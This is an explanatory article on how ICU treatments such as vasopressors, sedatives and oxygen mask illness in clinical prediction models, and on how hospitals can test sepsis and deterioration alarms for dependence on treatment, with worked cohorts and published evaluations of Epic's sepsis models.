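| Treatment | Effect on the reading | Mechanism | What could reveal the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressors | Blood pressure rises | They narrow blood vessels, which raises pressure even if tissues still receive too little blood | A rising dose, rising lactate, low urine output, cold or mottled skin |
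| Sedatives | Coma score falls and no longer reflects the brain's condition | They suppress consciousness | Pupil reactions, an examination during a pause in sedation, a brain scan |
| Antipyretics, such as paracetamol | Temperature falls | They block the chemical signals that raise the body's temperature setting | Temperature just before the next dose, white cell count, cultures |
| Beta-blockers | Heart rate stays low | They block the receptors through which adrenaline speeds up the heart | Falling blood pressure or haemoglobin, rising lactate, heart rate compared with the patient's usual rate |
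| Oxygen | Saturation stays normal | More oxygen in each breath makes up for failing lungs | Saturation divided by the fraction of inspired oxygen, breathing rate, carbon dioxide |

When a patient is on vasopressors, the dose often indicates how sick they are when the blood pressure no longer does. Suppose a patient's mean pressure is 70 mmHg at 08:00, 12:00 and 16:00, while the nurse raises norepinephrine from 0.05 to 0.12 and then 0.25 µg/kg/min. The pressure hasn't changed, but the patient needs five times as much drug to maintain it. Lactate is a useful second check, although epinephrine can itself raise it.

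Unlike the other treatments, sedatives make the reading look worse. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert), and a deeply sedated patient with a healthy brain may score 3. If the patient then has a brain haemorrhage, the score cannot fall. Some developers replace the scores of sedated patients with the last score before sedation, or with a normal one. This stops the drug's effect from looking like brain damage, but the model's input then stays the same whatever happens to the brain.

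Sedatives also affect the heart and circulation. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the ICU records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, to simulate how a patient's record might continue. When they added an order for the sedative dexmedetomidine at the start of ventilation, the predicted probability of a heart rate below 50 within six hours rose by 3.3 percentage points, about twice as much as with propofol or midazolam. All three drugs raised the predicted probability of low blood pressure by about two points. These are a model's forecasts, but they match the drugs' known side effects. A slow heart rate in a sedated patient is therefore weak evidence that the patient is not bleeding or infected.

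Antipyretics and beta-blockers are easy to overlook in the data. Paracetamol given every six hours can keep a patient's temperature below a fever cut-off all day, and dialysis can do the same by cooling the blood. Many patients take beta-blockers at home, and the effect can continue after admission even if the ICU drug table doesn't list them. A patient on a beta-blocker may have a heart rate of 85 while losing blood.

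Dividing oxygen saturation by the inspired oxygen fraction can reveal poor oxygenation in a patient whose saturation looks normal because of supplemental oxygen. A saturation of 95% on 30% oxygen gives a ratio of 317. The same saturation on 65% oxygen gives 146, just below the 148 that Lyu and colleagues used to separate two levels of oxygenation. But the two measurements are often recorded at different times, so a ratio can combine a current saturation with an old oxygen setting.

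### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of masking through prevented outcomes comes from a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning for predicting each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

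The pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to an ICU, and Caruana and colleagues concluded that this care lowered their risk to below average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have withheld the treatment that made these patients look safe. The project team chose not to use the neural networks on patients because, although they could have dealt with the asthma problem, they couldn't know what else the networks had learned.

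The 2015 study also analysed 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died, using a newer kind of model that shows how each input changes the risk. Asthma again seemed protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. These were hospital patients with pneumonia, not an ICU cohort. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of these effects in pneumonia records from 1987 and 1988. The odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

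The treatment explanation is plausible, but no one tested it directly. Caruana (2017) later recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors said quick admission was "probably" the reason. They also thought that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If so, some of the apparent protection came from what patients did before they reached a hospital.

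Caruana also points out that an insurer predicting deaths under existing care should use the pattern, even though a doctor deciding whether to admit someone should not.

### Two risks for the same patient

The insurer and the doctor need different quantities. Let X be all the patient data the model has at the time of the prediction, and let Y = 1 if the event occurs within the prediction window.

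*Risk under current care* is P(Y=1|X), the probability of the event among patients like this one who received the treatment staff chose. A model trained on hospital records in the usual way estimates this risk.

*Untreated risk* is P(Y(a=0)=1|X), where a is a treatment and Y(a=0) is the outcome the patient would have without it. No record contains this outcome for a patient who received the treatment.

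If a treatment works and staff give it to many patients, risk under current care is lower than untreated risk. This difference can mislead UK general practitioners who use the QRISK3 calculator when considering statins. The calculator estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins but ignored whether they started taking them later. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prediction meets causal inference* that such an estimate is too low if read as the risk without statins, which could lead doctors to prescribe statins too rarely.

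### A thousand patients with falling pressure

An invented cohort shows how this affects an alarm. In it, 1,000 ICU patients have the same pattern of falling blood pressure. The event is cardiac arrest or death within eight hours, so vasopressor use is not part of the label. The event occurs in 40 of the 800 patients on a vasopressor and 60 of the 200 who are not on one. The alarm threshold is 15%.

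| Group | Patients | Events | Observed risk | Score without treatment input | Score with yes/no input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 200 | 60 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Vasopressor, dose steady or falling | 700 | 14 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Vasopressor, dose rising | 100 | 26 | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% on average |

A model without treatment inputs learns the overall risk of 10% and gives that score to everyone. This score is below the threshold, so it triggers no alert for the 200 untreated patients, whose observed risk is twice the threshold. Checking the model's average prediction would not reveal the problem, because it predicts 100 events and 100 occur.

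Adding a yes/no input for vasopressors raises the untreated patients' score to 30%, and the alarm now catches 60 of the 100 events. But every treated patient gets a score of 5%, including both the 700 who are stable on the drug and the 100 whose doses are rising. Those 100 patients have 26 of the 40 events in the treated group, a risk of 26%.

If the model also received the change in dose, it could raise an alarm for both the untreated patients and those with rising doses. It would then raise 300 alarms and catch 86 events, for a precision of 29%.

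The yes/no input also helps only if staff have started the drug before the model calculates the score. Suppose all 1,000 patients are untreated at 14:00 and 800 receive a vasopressor at 14:20. At 14:00 the input is "no" for everyone, and using the 14:20 decision instead would be label leakage, so the model gives all of them 10%. That figure depends on staff treating most of these patients soon afterwards, and it is too low for a patient whose treatment is delayed because the nurse and doctor are busy elsewhere.

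### Why the 30% may not be the untreated risk

The 30% is the risk among the 200 patients to whom staff did not give a vasopressor. Staff had reasons for their choices, so the same risk can't be assumed for all 1,000 patients had none of them received one.

Doctors may have withheld the drug from patients who looked well despite the falling pressure, in which case the 800 treated patients would have had a risk above 30% without it. But 30% could also be too high an estimate for the treated patients. Suppose that 50 of the 200 untreated patients were dying and had agreed with their doctors not to have further life support, and that 40 of these 50 had the event. The other 150, who could still receive the drug, had 20 events, an observed risk of 13%, which is below the alarm threshold.

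Training a model only on the untreated patients doesn't solve this, because it gives the same 30%. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this another way of conditioning on treatment, with the same problems as adding treatment as an input. If developers also drop patients who start treatment later, they add another bias, because they are using information from the future to choose whom to include.

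Three assumptions would make the 30% a causal estimate:

- *Exchangeability*: among patients with the same X, treated and untreated patients would have had the same risk if staff had treated neither group. This requires X to include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome.
- *Consistency*: "untreated" means the same well-defined thing for every patient. A patient who gets two litres of fluid instead of a vasopressor and one who gets nothing are not equally untreated.
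- *Positivity*: patients with every combination of characteristics had some chance of going without the drug. If staff always treat a mean pressure of 45 mmHg, the records contain no evidence of what happens when they don't.

Another difficulty in the ICU is that many model inputs are consequences of earlier treatment. A blood pressure of 68 mmHg in a patient on norepinephrine is partly due to the drug. Comparing this patient with an untreated patient at 68 removes some of the drug effect that the comparison should measure. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million UK adults. Smoking seemed protective, probably because the model also included lung diseases that smoking causes. Policymakers initially took the result at face value, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

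In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) show how hard it is to estimate untreated risk from real records. They used data on 22,251 Dutch patients in hospital with Covid-19 and counted ICU admission as the treatment. For one 75-year-old man with two medical conditions, they calculated the four risks defined in the 2020 paper by van Geloven and colleagues, each over 28 days. In the formulas, T is the time until death, V is the time until ICU admission and t is 28 days. All four risks are conditional on X.

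| Quantity | Formula | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | P(T ≤ t) | Will he die, given how hospitals used their ICUs? | 40% |
| Composite risk | P(min(T, V) ≤ t) | Will he die or enter an ICU? | 46% |
| Risk while untreated | P(T ≤ t and T < V) | Will he die before entering an ICU? | 33% |
| Untreated risk | P(T(v=∞) ≤ t) | Would he die if no one ever admitted him to an ICU? | 39% |

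The last estimate came out one point lower than the first, although it should be higher because intensive care saves some patients. Prosepe and colleagues attribute this mainly to confounders missing from their data, which did not include breathing rate or oxygen saturation. An ICU database has both but lacks much of what a doctor sees at the bedside, and weighting methods can balance treated and untreated patients only on recorded factors.

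### Which risk an alarm needs

The 2020 paper argues that only untreated risk can guide a decision to start treatment. If staff change treatment because of a prediction, current-care risk, composite risk and risk while untreated all become inaccurate, because each depends on the old pattern of treatment. On this view, an alarm meant to prompt a doctor to start a vasopressor has to estimate what will happen to the patient without it.

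Many developers use a different quantity from the one their purpose requires. Prosepe and colleagues reviewed 33 published Covid-19 models and found that developers recommended 21 of them for treatment decisions without a suitable analysis. The papers for 12 of those 21 did not mention later treatment. Only five of the 33 models clearly matched their stated aim, and all five predicted a composite outcome. The circEWS label is also partly composite, because starting a vasopressor can complete the definition of circulatory failure.

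Untreated risk does not suit every ICU alarm. Many ICU patients would die without their current treatment, so an alarm based on untreated risk would sound for almost everyone on a ventilator or a high dose of norepinephrine. Staff already know that these patients depend on that support. A hospital also cannot check predictions of untreated risk directly, but it can compare predictions of current-care risk with what happened.

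Current-care risk has legitimate uses too. It can help doctors tell patients what to expect, and Prosepe and colleagues suggest using it to choose patients for trials of treatments that are not yet part of standard care. A high current-care risk also identifies patients who are likely to deteriorate despite treatment, which is arguably what an alarm should do, although van Geloven and colleagues (2024) object that it doesn't show whether more aggressive treatment would help. A low current-care risk is more dangerous, because it may be low only due to the treatment that someone is considering withholding.

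Much of the disagreement comes from discussing "treatment" as if an ICU patient either had it or did not. The useful question is what will happen to a patient who is not on a vasopressor if nobody starts one, or to a patient already on norepinephrine if staff continue as they are. The framework in the 2020 paper allows for such alternatives, but developers have to define them precisely. "Continue as they are" could mean keeping the dose fixed, or letting the nurse adjust it to hold the pressure at 65 mmHg. Prosepe and colleagues add that developers can treat other therapies as usual care if the model won't affect their use. For example, developers of an alarm for starting vasopressors can assume that patients will still receive oxygen as usual.

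Even an accurate estimate of a patient's risk without treatment does not show that treatment will help. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) cites two randomised trials of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. The alerts changed what doctors did, but neither trial found a benefit for patients. In the non-teaching hospitals of one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts.

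### Haemoglobin and age at King's College Hospital

Logan Ellis and colleagues were concerned that masking can distort researchers' comparisons of alarms. Many hospitals already use an early warning score based on vital signs. When the score prompts staff to save a patient, the training data record that patient as a survivor. A model may then learn to find patients who will deteriorate whatever anyone does, and miss those who would benefit from help. It may also look better than the existing score in a test on old records, because the test counts the existing score's successes as false alarms.

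To illustrate this, the team compared two single predictors of death within 24 hours, using data from King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin predicted death no better than chance, and age was far stronger. But low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat, while they can do nothing about a patient's age. The team asks whether a doctor called to see a patient with anaemia should therefore review the oldest patient on the ward instead.

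The experiment is a good reason not to choose inputs by accuracy alone, but it does not show that treatment caused haemoglobin's poor result. Many hospital patients have long-standing anaemia that will not kill them within a day, so haemoglobin's link with death could be weak even without transfusions. Separating the two explanations would require data on who received blood and why. The team notes that adding such data would introduce confounding by indication and confounding that changes over time. They propose detecting when a patient enters a "risk state" instead of predicting outcomes, possibly using severity scores learned without outcomes.

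### Risk curves that bend at treatment thresholds

Lengerich and colleagues looked for masking in the shape of a model's risk curves. Doctors often start treatment when a laboratory result passes a round number. If the treatment works, risk rises up to that number and then drops, even though the illness is more severe beyond it.

The team trained generalised additive models on ICU patients from three versions of the MIMIC data, the newest of which contributed 76,540 hospitalisations. These models calculate a separate risk curve for each input and add the results together. Software then searched each curve for jumps and peaks. It identified jumps by comparing how well the data fitted the original curve and a version with the jump smoothed out. It identified peaks by finding points where a rising curve began to fall. The team ignored dips because a dip usually marks the healthy range.

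One of the clearest results was for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In MIMIC-IV, risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Sodium showed a similar pattern in all three versions. Risk began to fall at 150 mEq/L, where doctors more often gave water and electrolytes, and patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than patients at 145. Lengerich and colleagues argue that any accurate model trained on these data has learned this sodium pattern. Such a model's risk score can fall as a patient's sodium rises from 149 to 156.

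The timing of treatment and the bend in the curve are strong clues, but they do not prove that treatment lowered the risk. Some patients with very high creatinine have long-standing kidney disease and were already on regular dialysis before admission. They may be less acutely ill than someone whose creatinine has risen from 1 to 4 in two days. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing a causal link would need prospective studies, and that some jumps may come from sparse data.

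The curves also changed over the years. An older version of the data showed a steep rise in risk at moderately high levels of blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, but this rise had largely disappeared in the newer data. The team thinks better treatment is the likely reason. If so, a model trained on the older records reflects care that the hospital no longer gives.

A hospital team can do a simple version of this check by asking the developer for the risk curve of each important input and marking the values at which its unit starts or increases treatment. If risk drops just past one of these values, the team can plot how often patients at each level of that input received the treatment. A jump in treatment at the same value is a reason to suspect masking.

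### When treatment makes a patient look sicker

Masking lowers a model's risk estimate for treated patients, while confounding by indication can raise it. Suppose 100 patients have an untreated risk of 50% and 900 have a risk of 10%. Doctors give a drug only to the first group, and it halves their risk to 25%. If the model's inputs include no other sign of how sick the patients were, it will predict two and a half times as much risk for patients on the drug as for everyone else.

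Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication into a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, built on the primary care records of more than 400,000 people. The model gave her a five-year risk of 11%. When they changed only the medication to "no", the risk fell to 8%, although stopping her tablets would be unlikely to protect her. The likely explanation is that earlier high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led to the prescription and also raised her risk.

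Lyu and colleagues found the same problem with norepinephrine in the ICU. When they added an order for the drug to the records of patients with low blood pressure, the predicted probability that the next mean pressure would reach 65 mmHg fell by 1.4 percentage points, although it should have risen. In a standard tabular model trained on the same data, it fell by 14.7 points. Adding pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect blood pressure, left the forecast almost unchanged, so the model was not simply lowering its forecast after any drug order.

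The error can also make a patient look safer than they are. In patients with high potassium, an order for more potassium lowered the model's predicted reading almost as much as an order for insulin, which does lower potassium. Lyu and colleagues suggest that orders reflect judgements missing from the record. For example, a doctor might disregard a high result because the blood sample was damaged.

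Which effect is stronger depends on how well the treatment works, how consistently staff give it and how much of the patient's severity the model can detect from other inputs. Treated patients had the lower risk in the invented cohort of 1,000 but the higher risk in the New Zealand model. A vasopressor input could therefore lower the scores in one hospital's model and raise them in another's, even for the same drug and illness.

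Confounding by indication can also prevent an alarm. If a model has learned to associate norepinephrine with danger, a patient with falling blood pressure gets a lower risk score until a doctor recognises the problem and starts the drug.

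## Testing whether an alarm depends on treatment

To find out whether an alarm depends on treatment, a hospital has to test the alarm on patient records, preferably its own. The table lists six tests in order of how much access they require. Each result in the last column can also have a cause other than dependence on treatment, so one test is rarely enough.

| Test | What the team needs | Result that calls for a closer look |
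|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-treatment evaluation | Stored scores, event times, order times | Performance falls when only scores from before the first order count |
| 2. Scoring every prediction | The same | The alarm does much worse hour by hour than patient by patient |
| 3. Splitting results by drug exposure | The same, plus infusion records | The alarm misses far more events in treated patients |
| 4. Changing only the drug entry | A copy of the model that the team can run | The score moves across the alarm threshold |
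| 5. Retraining without treatment inputs | Training data, usually with the developer's help | Performance falls |
| 6. Comparing hospitals | Results from places that prescribe differently | Performance falls where prescribing differs |

### Before the first test

The team should write down what counts as an event, when time zero falls and which action shows that staff already suspected the event. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) calls such an action a *recognition proxy*. A written note of concern is closest to the doctor's first suspicion, but doctors often write notes late or not at all. Test orders have clear times, though some are routine. Treatments usually come later. Yang and colleagues advise choosing the proxy before the analysis and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives. Even then, an alarm that comes before the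 first order may come after a nurse has told a doctor she is worried.

The usual proxies need adapting for an ICU. Many patients arrive already on antibiotics, and some units measure lactate with every blood gas, so cutting the record at the first order could remove almost the whole stay. A new antibiotic after two days without a change, or a culture outside the routine schedule, is a better sign that clinicians newly suspect an infection. For a circulatory alarm, the team could use the first fluid bolus, the start of a vasopressor or an increase in its dose.

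The scores should ideally come from a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but staff do not see its output. If staff do see it, they may respond to a false alarm by ordering a culture and a course of antibiotics. If the patient is then labeled septic partly because of those orders, the false alarm counts as a correct early warning.

### Pre-treatment evaluation

*Pre-treatment evaluation* measures a model's performance only on predictions made before staff ordered the tests or treatments that show they suspected the event. Evaluators find each patient's first such order, discard every prediction from that moment on and recalculate performance.

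Suppose an ICU has 200 events in a year, and the alarm fired before time zero in 140 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. The team then compares the time of each alarm with the time of the first order.

| When the alarm first fired | Events |
|---|---|
| Before the first order | 50 |
| After the first order but before time zero | 90 |
| Not before time zero | 60 |
| Total | 200 |

Only 50 of the 200 events had an alarm before staff acted, so sensitivity falls from 70% to 25%.

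The other 90 alarms may still have been useful, since an alarm ten minutes after a lactate order might speed up the antibiotics. They also don't prove that the model used the orders, because the same drop in blood pressure may have prompted first the doctor's order and then the alarm.

The alarm's success rate also depends on which cases the team counts. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 cases, staff placed an order before the model produced its first score, so the alarm could not have come before the order. Among the other 160, it caught 50, or 31%. The team should report both figures, since 25% is the share of all events in which the alarm could have given staff new information and 31% is a fairer measure of the model.

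### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied this test to a sepsis model that Epic Systems supplies with its hospital records software. Version 1 of the model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. The team used data from 77,582 adult hospitalizations, in and outside the ICU, at the University of Michigan's medical centre from 2018 to 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%). The hospital's alarm threshold was 6.

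The signs of recognition were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture. For each patient, the team took the highest score before each of three cut-off points.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
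| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row has little clinical meaning because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. Limiting the evaluation to scores from before treatment lowered performance from 0.62 to 0.47. On those earlier scores, the model ranked patients no better than chance and flagged one septic patient in five.

Kamran and colleagues also evaluated the model using only the scores from before a given kind of order. The AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures and 0.61 before fluids. It was 0.49 before the first diagnostic order of either kind and 0.55 before the first treatment order. They think the model benefited from clinicians' intuition, which diagnostic orders reflect, but note that these orders also tend to come earlier, which makes the task harder.

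Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the study, suggests in the University of Michigan news article *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The article also makes the common mistake of explaining the AUROC of 0.87 as the model correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time. An AUROC describes how a model ranks pairs of patients.

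An earlier cut-off leaves any model with less data, so the fall to 0.47 does not by itself show how much the Epic model relied on orders. Septic patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This was a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so much of the Epic model's fall could have happened without any use of orders. The Epic model's larger drop is consistent with dependence on treatment, but the comparison covers only two models at one hospital.

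It is clear that version 1 gave Michigan's doctors almost no useful ranking before they acted. Why it failed is less certain.

A simple before-and-after comparison also doesn't show how early an alarm comes. Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, reported results at fixed intervals instead. In four US emergency departments, their models had flagged 36.1% of sepsis cases three hours before the first intravenous antibiotic order, 49.9% two hours before and 68.3% one hour before. These figures include flagged patients who had no antibiotic order in the first 12 hours.

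One of their models used only information from triage, including the nurse's free-text note. It caught 97.5% of septic patients for whom staff started sepsis screening at triage and 76% of the others. The first group may have had more obvious symptoms, but the note also contains the nurse's impression of the patient. Cutting the record at the first order does not remove that impression. Several members of the team worked for Vital Software, so an independent test would be useful.

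### Version 2 and the effect of time zero

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is an ensemble of decision trees that a hospital can train on its own patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The model scored patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 encounters, 68.1% of which were emergency-department visits that ended without admission.

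The AUROC per encounter was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for SEP-1 (the definition behind US hospital quality reporting) and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event (a public health surveillance definition). The AUROC of individual scores for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline to ICU patients having more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank.

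They then repeated Kamran's test, keeping only scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Performance did not fall for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, but the AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1. They concluded that version 2 does not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognise sepsis.

The Sepsis-3 result is unchanged partly because of how this study defines time zero, which is the earlier of the culture and the antibiotics. The main analysis already excludes every score after that point, so also excluding scores after the order for the same culture or antibiotic can remove very little. For the invented accident patient, the doctor ordered a culture at 09:20 and the nurse drew it at 09:50. The extra exclusion removes the scores from 09:30 and 09:45 if time zero is 09:50, and none if time zero is the order itself. The Adult Sepsis Event has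 a similar problem because cultures and antibiotics also help set its time zero.

SEP-1 provides a better test because its time zero depends on abnormal vital signs, blood counts and organ function. The small fall under SEP-1 is some evidence that version 2 relies less on cultures and antibiotics than version 1.

Lactate orders do not set the Sepsis-3 time zero either. For these orders, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Losing useful information should lower both measures, so the drop in AUROC may not mean that the model depends on the order.

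A change in which patients are compared would explain both results. Random scoring gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of patients with the event, so the measure tends to rise as sepsis becomes more common in the group. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, 30 involve sepsis, and staff order a lactate in 100, including 25 of the septic ones. Keeping only encounters with a lactate order raises the share with sepsis from 3% to 25%. The 900 excluded encounters mostly involve patients who are well and easy to rank below a septic patient, so the AUROC falls even if the model's scores are unchanged.

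Other results from the same study make this plausible. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.75 without a cutoff at any order. In the most urgent triage category, 18.2% had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.74 and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.34. The lactate result therefore does not show whether version 2 depends on lactate orders.

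A hospital can avoid this ambiguity by recalculating the ordinary result for only the patients who remain after the cut. If the AUROC for these patients is 0.76 with all scores before time zero and 0.75 with only those before the lactate order, excluding the later scores made little difference. If it falls from 0.86 to 0.75, the excluded scores mattered, although some of the fall may come from having less time and data. Yang and colleagues warn that a cut changes both which patients are included and the share who have the event, so the fall in AUROC does not directly measure what clinicians contributed.

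*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* offers stronger evidence for version 2. It covers 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when the team used scores up to the time of Sepsis-3. When they moved the event time back to the earliest antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the range fell only to 0.80 to 0.90. Patients with no earlier order kept their original event time, so the analysis included patients whether or not they had one.

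The alarms in this study were live and could have influenced the orders. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. This rule excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site, so the result doesn't cover many of the patients who met the criteria soonest. The team did not analyse ICU patients separately.

For a high-stakes alarm, a hospital can set time zero without using orders. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers look at each record as it stood at successive times, without seeing the model's scores or what happened next, and judge whether the deterioration was already recognisable. In their example, reviewers assessing a patient three days after pancreatic surgery see only the observations, drain output and laboratory results available by 06:00. The method is slow, so they propose using it on a sample. It also needs more than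 one reviewer, because doctors will disagree about when a change became clear.

### Scoring every prediction

The main results of Kamran and Dutta use only each patient's highest score before the cut-off, but a nurse has to respond to alarms throughout a patient's stay. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice of score matters. They used 31,951 emergency and inpatient stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where version 2 was running silently without local training.

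The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who did not develop it. The AUROC was 0.86. The prediction-level analysis started two hours after admission. Every hour, it used the highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The AUROC, averaged over the stay, was 0.62. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% in the patient-level analysis to about 4% in the prediction-level analysis, so the number of false alarms per true alarm rose from six to 24.

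The patient-level method uses the time of sepsis onset to decide which scores count. An alarm that fires two days before onset is false under an eight-hour window, but the method discards it. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

Training data can contain a similar mismatch. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes training sets in which positive records stop at the onset of sepsis and negative records run until discharge. A model can then learn that weaning from a ventilator, which tends to happen near discharge, means "no sepsis".

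The highest-score method can also make a model look worse than it is. A patient's highest score tends to be higher when it is taken over a longer period. In Kamran's data, the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, while the median septic patient met the criteria after five hours. If the analysis included scores up to discharge for patients without sepsis, the longer period could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

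The gap between the two methods was much smaller at Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC was 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction. Local training may account for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay before averaging. At Tufts, 72.4% of sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and alarms were also most common soon after arrival. If a team instead pools scores from all hours, giving higher scores to new arrivals raises the model's AUROC.

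Hospitals often mute an alarm after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had triggered mutes that silenced useful later alarms. A hospital should therefore test the alarm with the muting rule it plans to use.

Prediction-level results also depend on the chosen window. They give more weight to long stays, because a model that scores every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. The method alone does not test for dependence on treatment, since the Tufts analysis included scores from after staff had placed orders. A team should combine it with the pre-treatment cut.

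### Splitting results by drug exposure

An alarm can work well before treatment starts and then fail to detect further deterioration in treated patients. To check for this, the team splits the results by whether the patient was on the drug when the model made its prediction.

In a second invented audit, the event is cardiac arrest or death within eight hours, as in the cohort of 1,000 patients. The alarm catches 60 of the 100 events.

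| At the time of prediction | Events | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on a vasopressor | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| On a vasopressor | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| All patients | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The alarm's overall sensitivity is 60%, but it detects 80% of events in untreated patients and 30% in treated patients. If the hospital moves it to a cardiac unit where 80% of events occur in patients on vasopressors, and sensitivity within each group stays the same, overall sensitivity will fall to 40%.

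The estimates, including the 30% figure, are rough because there are so few events. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 45% for treated patients and 68% to 88% for untreated patients. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The split shows where the alarm fails but not why. Treatment may mask the warning signs, or treated patients may die of different causes, such as a sudden arrhythmia that gives no warning in the record. To investigate, the team can compare treated and untreated patients with similar diagnoses and severity, and read the records of the 28 missed events.

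The team also has to define exposure by the treatment a patient is receiving at the time of each prediction. If it counts everyone who received a vasopressor at any point in the stay, the treated group will include patients whose alarm fired before their doctor started the drug. Those early successes would hide the failures that came after treatment began. Steady and rising doses need separate rows, as in the cohort of 1,000. The team should also compare false alarms between the groups, because an alarm could reach high sensitivity in treated patients by sounding for almost all of them.

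### Changing only the drug entry

A team that can run the model can change one drug entry in a real record and see how the score moves. This shows directly whether the model responds to that entry, but the result is easy to misread.

Suppose a patient has a mean pressure of 70 mmHg on norepinephrine at 0.25 µg/kg/min. The model puts his risk at 22%, above the alarm threshold of 15%. When the team sets the dose to zero in the record, the score falls to 9%. A lower score is appropriate because the edited record describes someone who maintains a pressure of 70 without norepinephrine, and such a person is at lower risk.

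The edited record may also describe a patient who could not exist. Without the drug, this man's pressure might be 45. Other entries, such as his organ failure score or the hours since the pump started, may still show that the infusion is running. The model was probably never trained on such a combination, so its score could be almost anything. The change in score never estimates what would happen if a nurse stopped the pump.

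The test is more reliable for orders that have not yet had time to affect the patient. A patient's temperature and white cell count at 09:21 will be the same whether or not a doctor orders an antibiotic at 09:20, so both versions of the record are possible. If adding the order raises the score from 8% to 19%, the order alone has triggered the alarm. The team can repeat this in several hundred records and report how many scores cross the alarm threshold. It should also add an irrelevant drug as a control, as Lyu and colleagues did with pantoprazole.

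A team that cannot run the model can get a rougher answer from stored data by comparing each patient's last score before a treatment order with the first score after it. This comparison uses real records, but the score may also have changed for other reasons, such as a new blood pressure reading.

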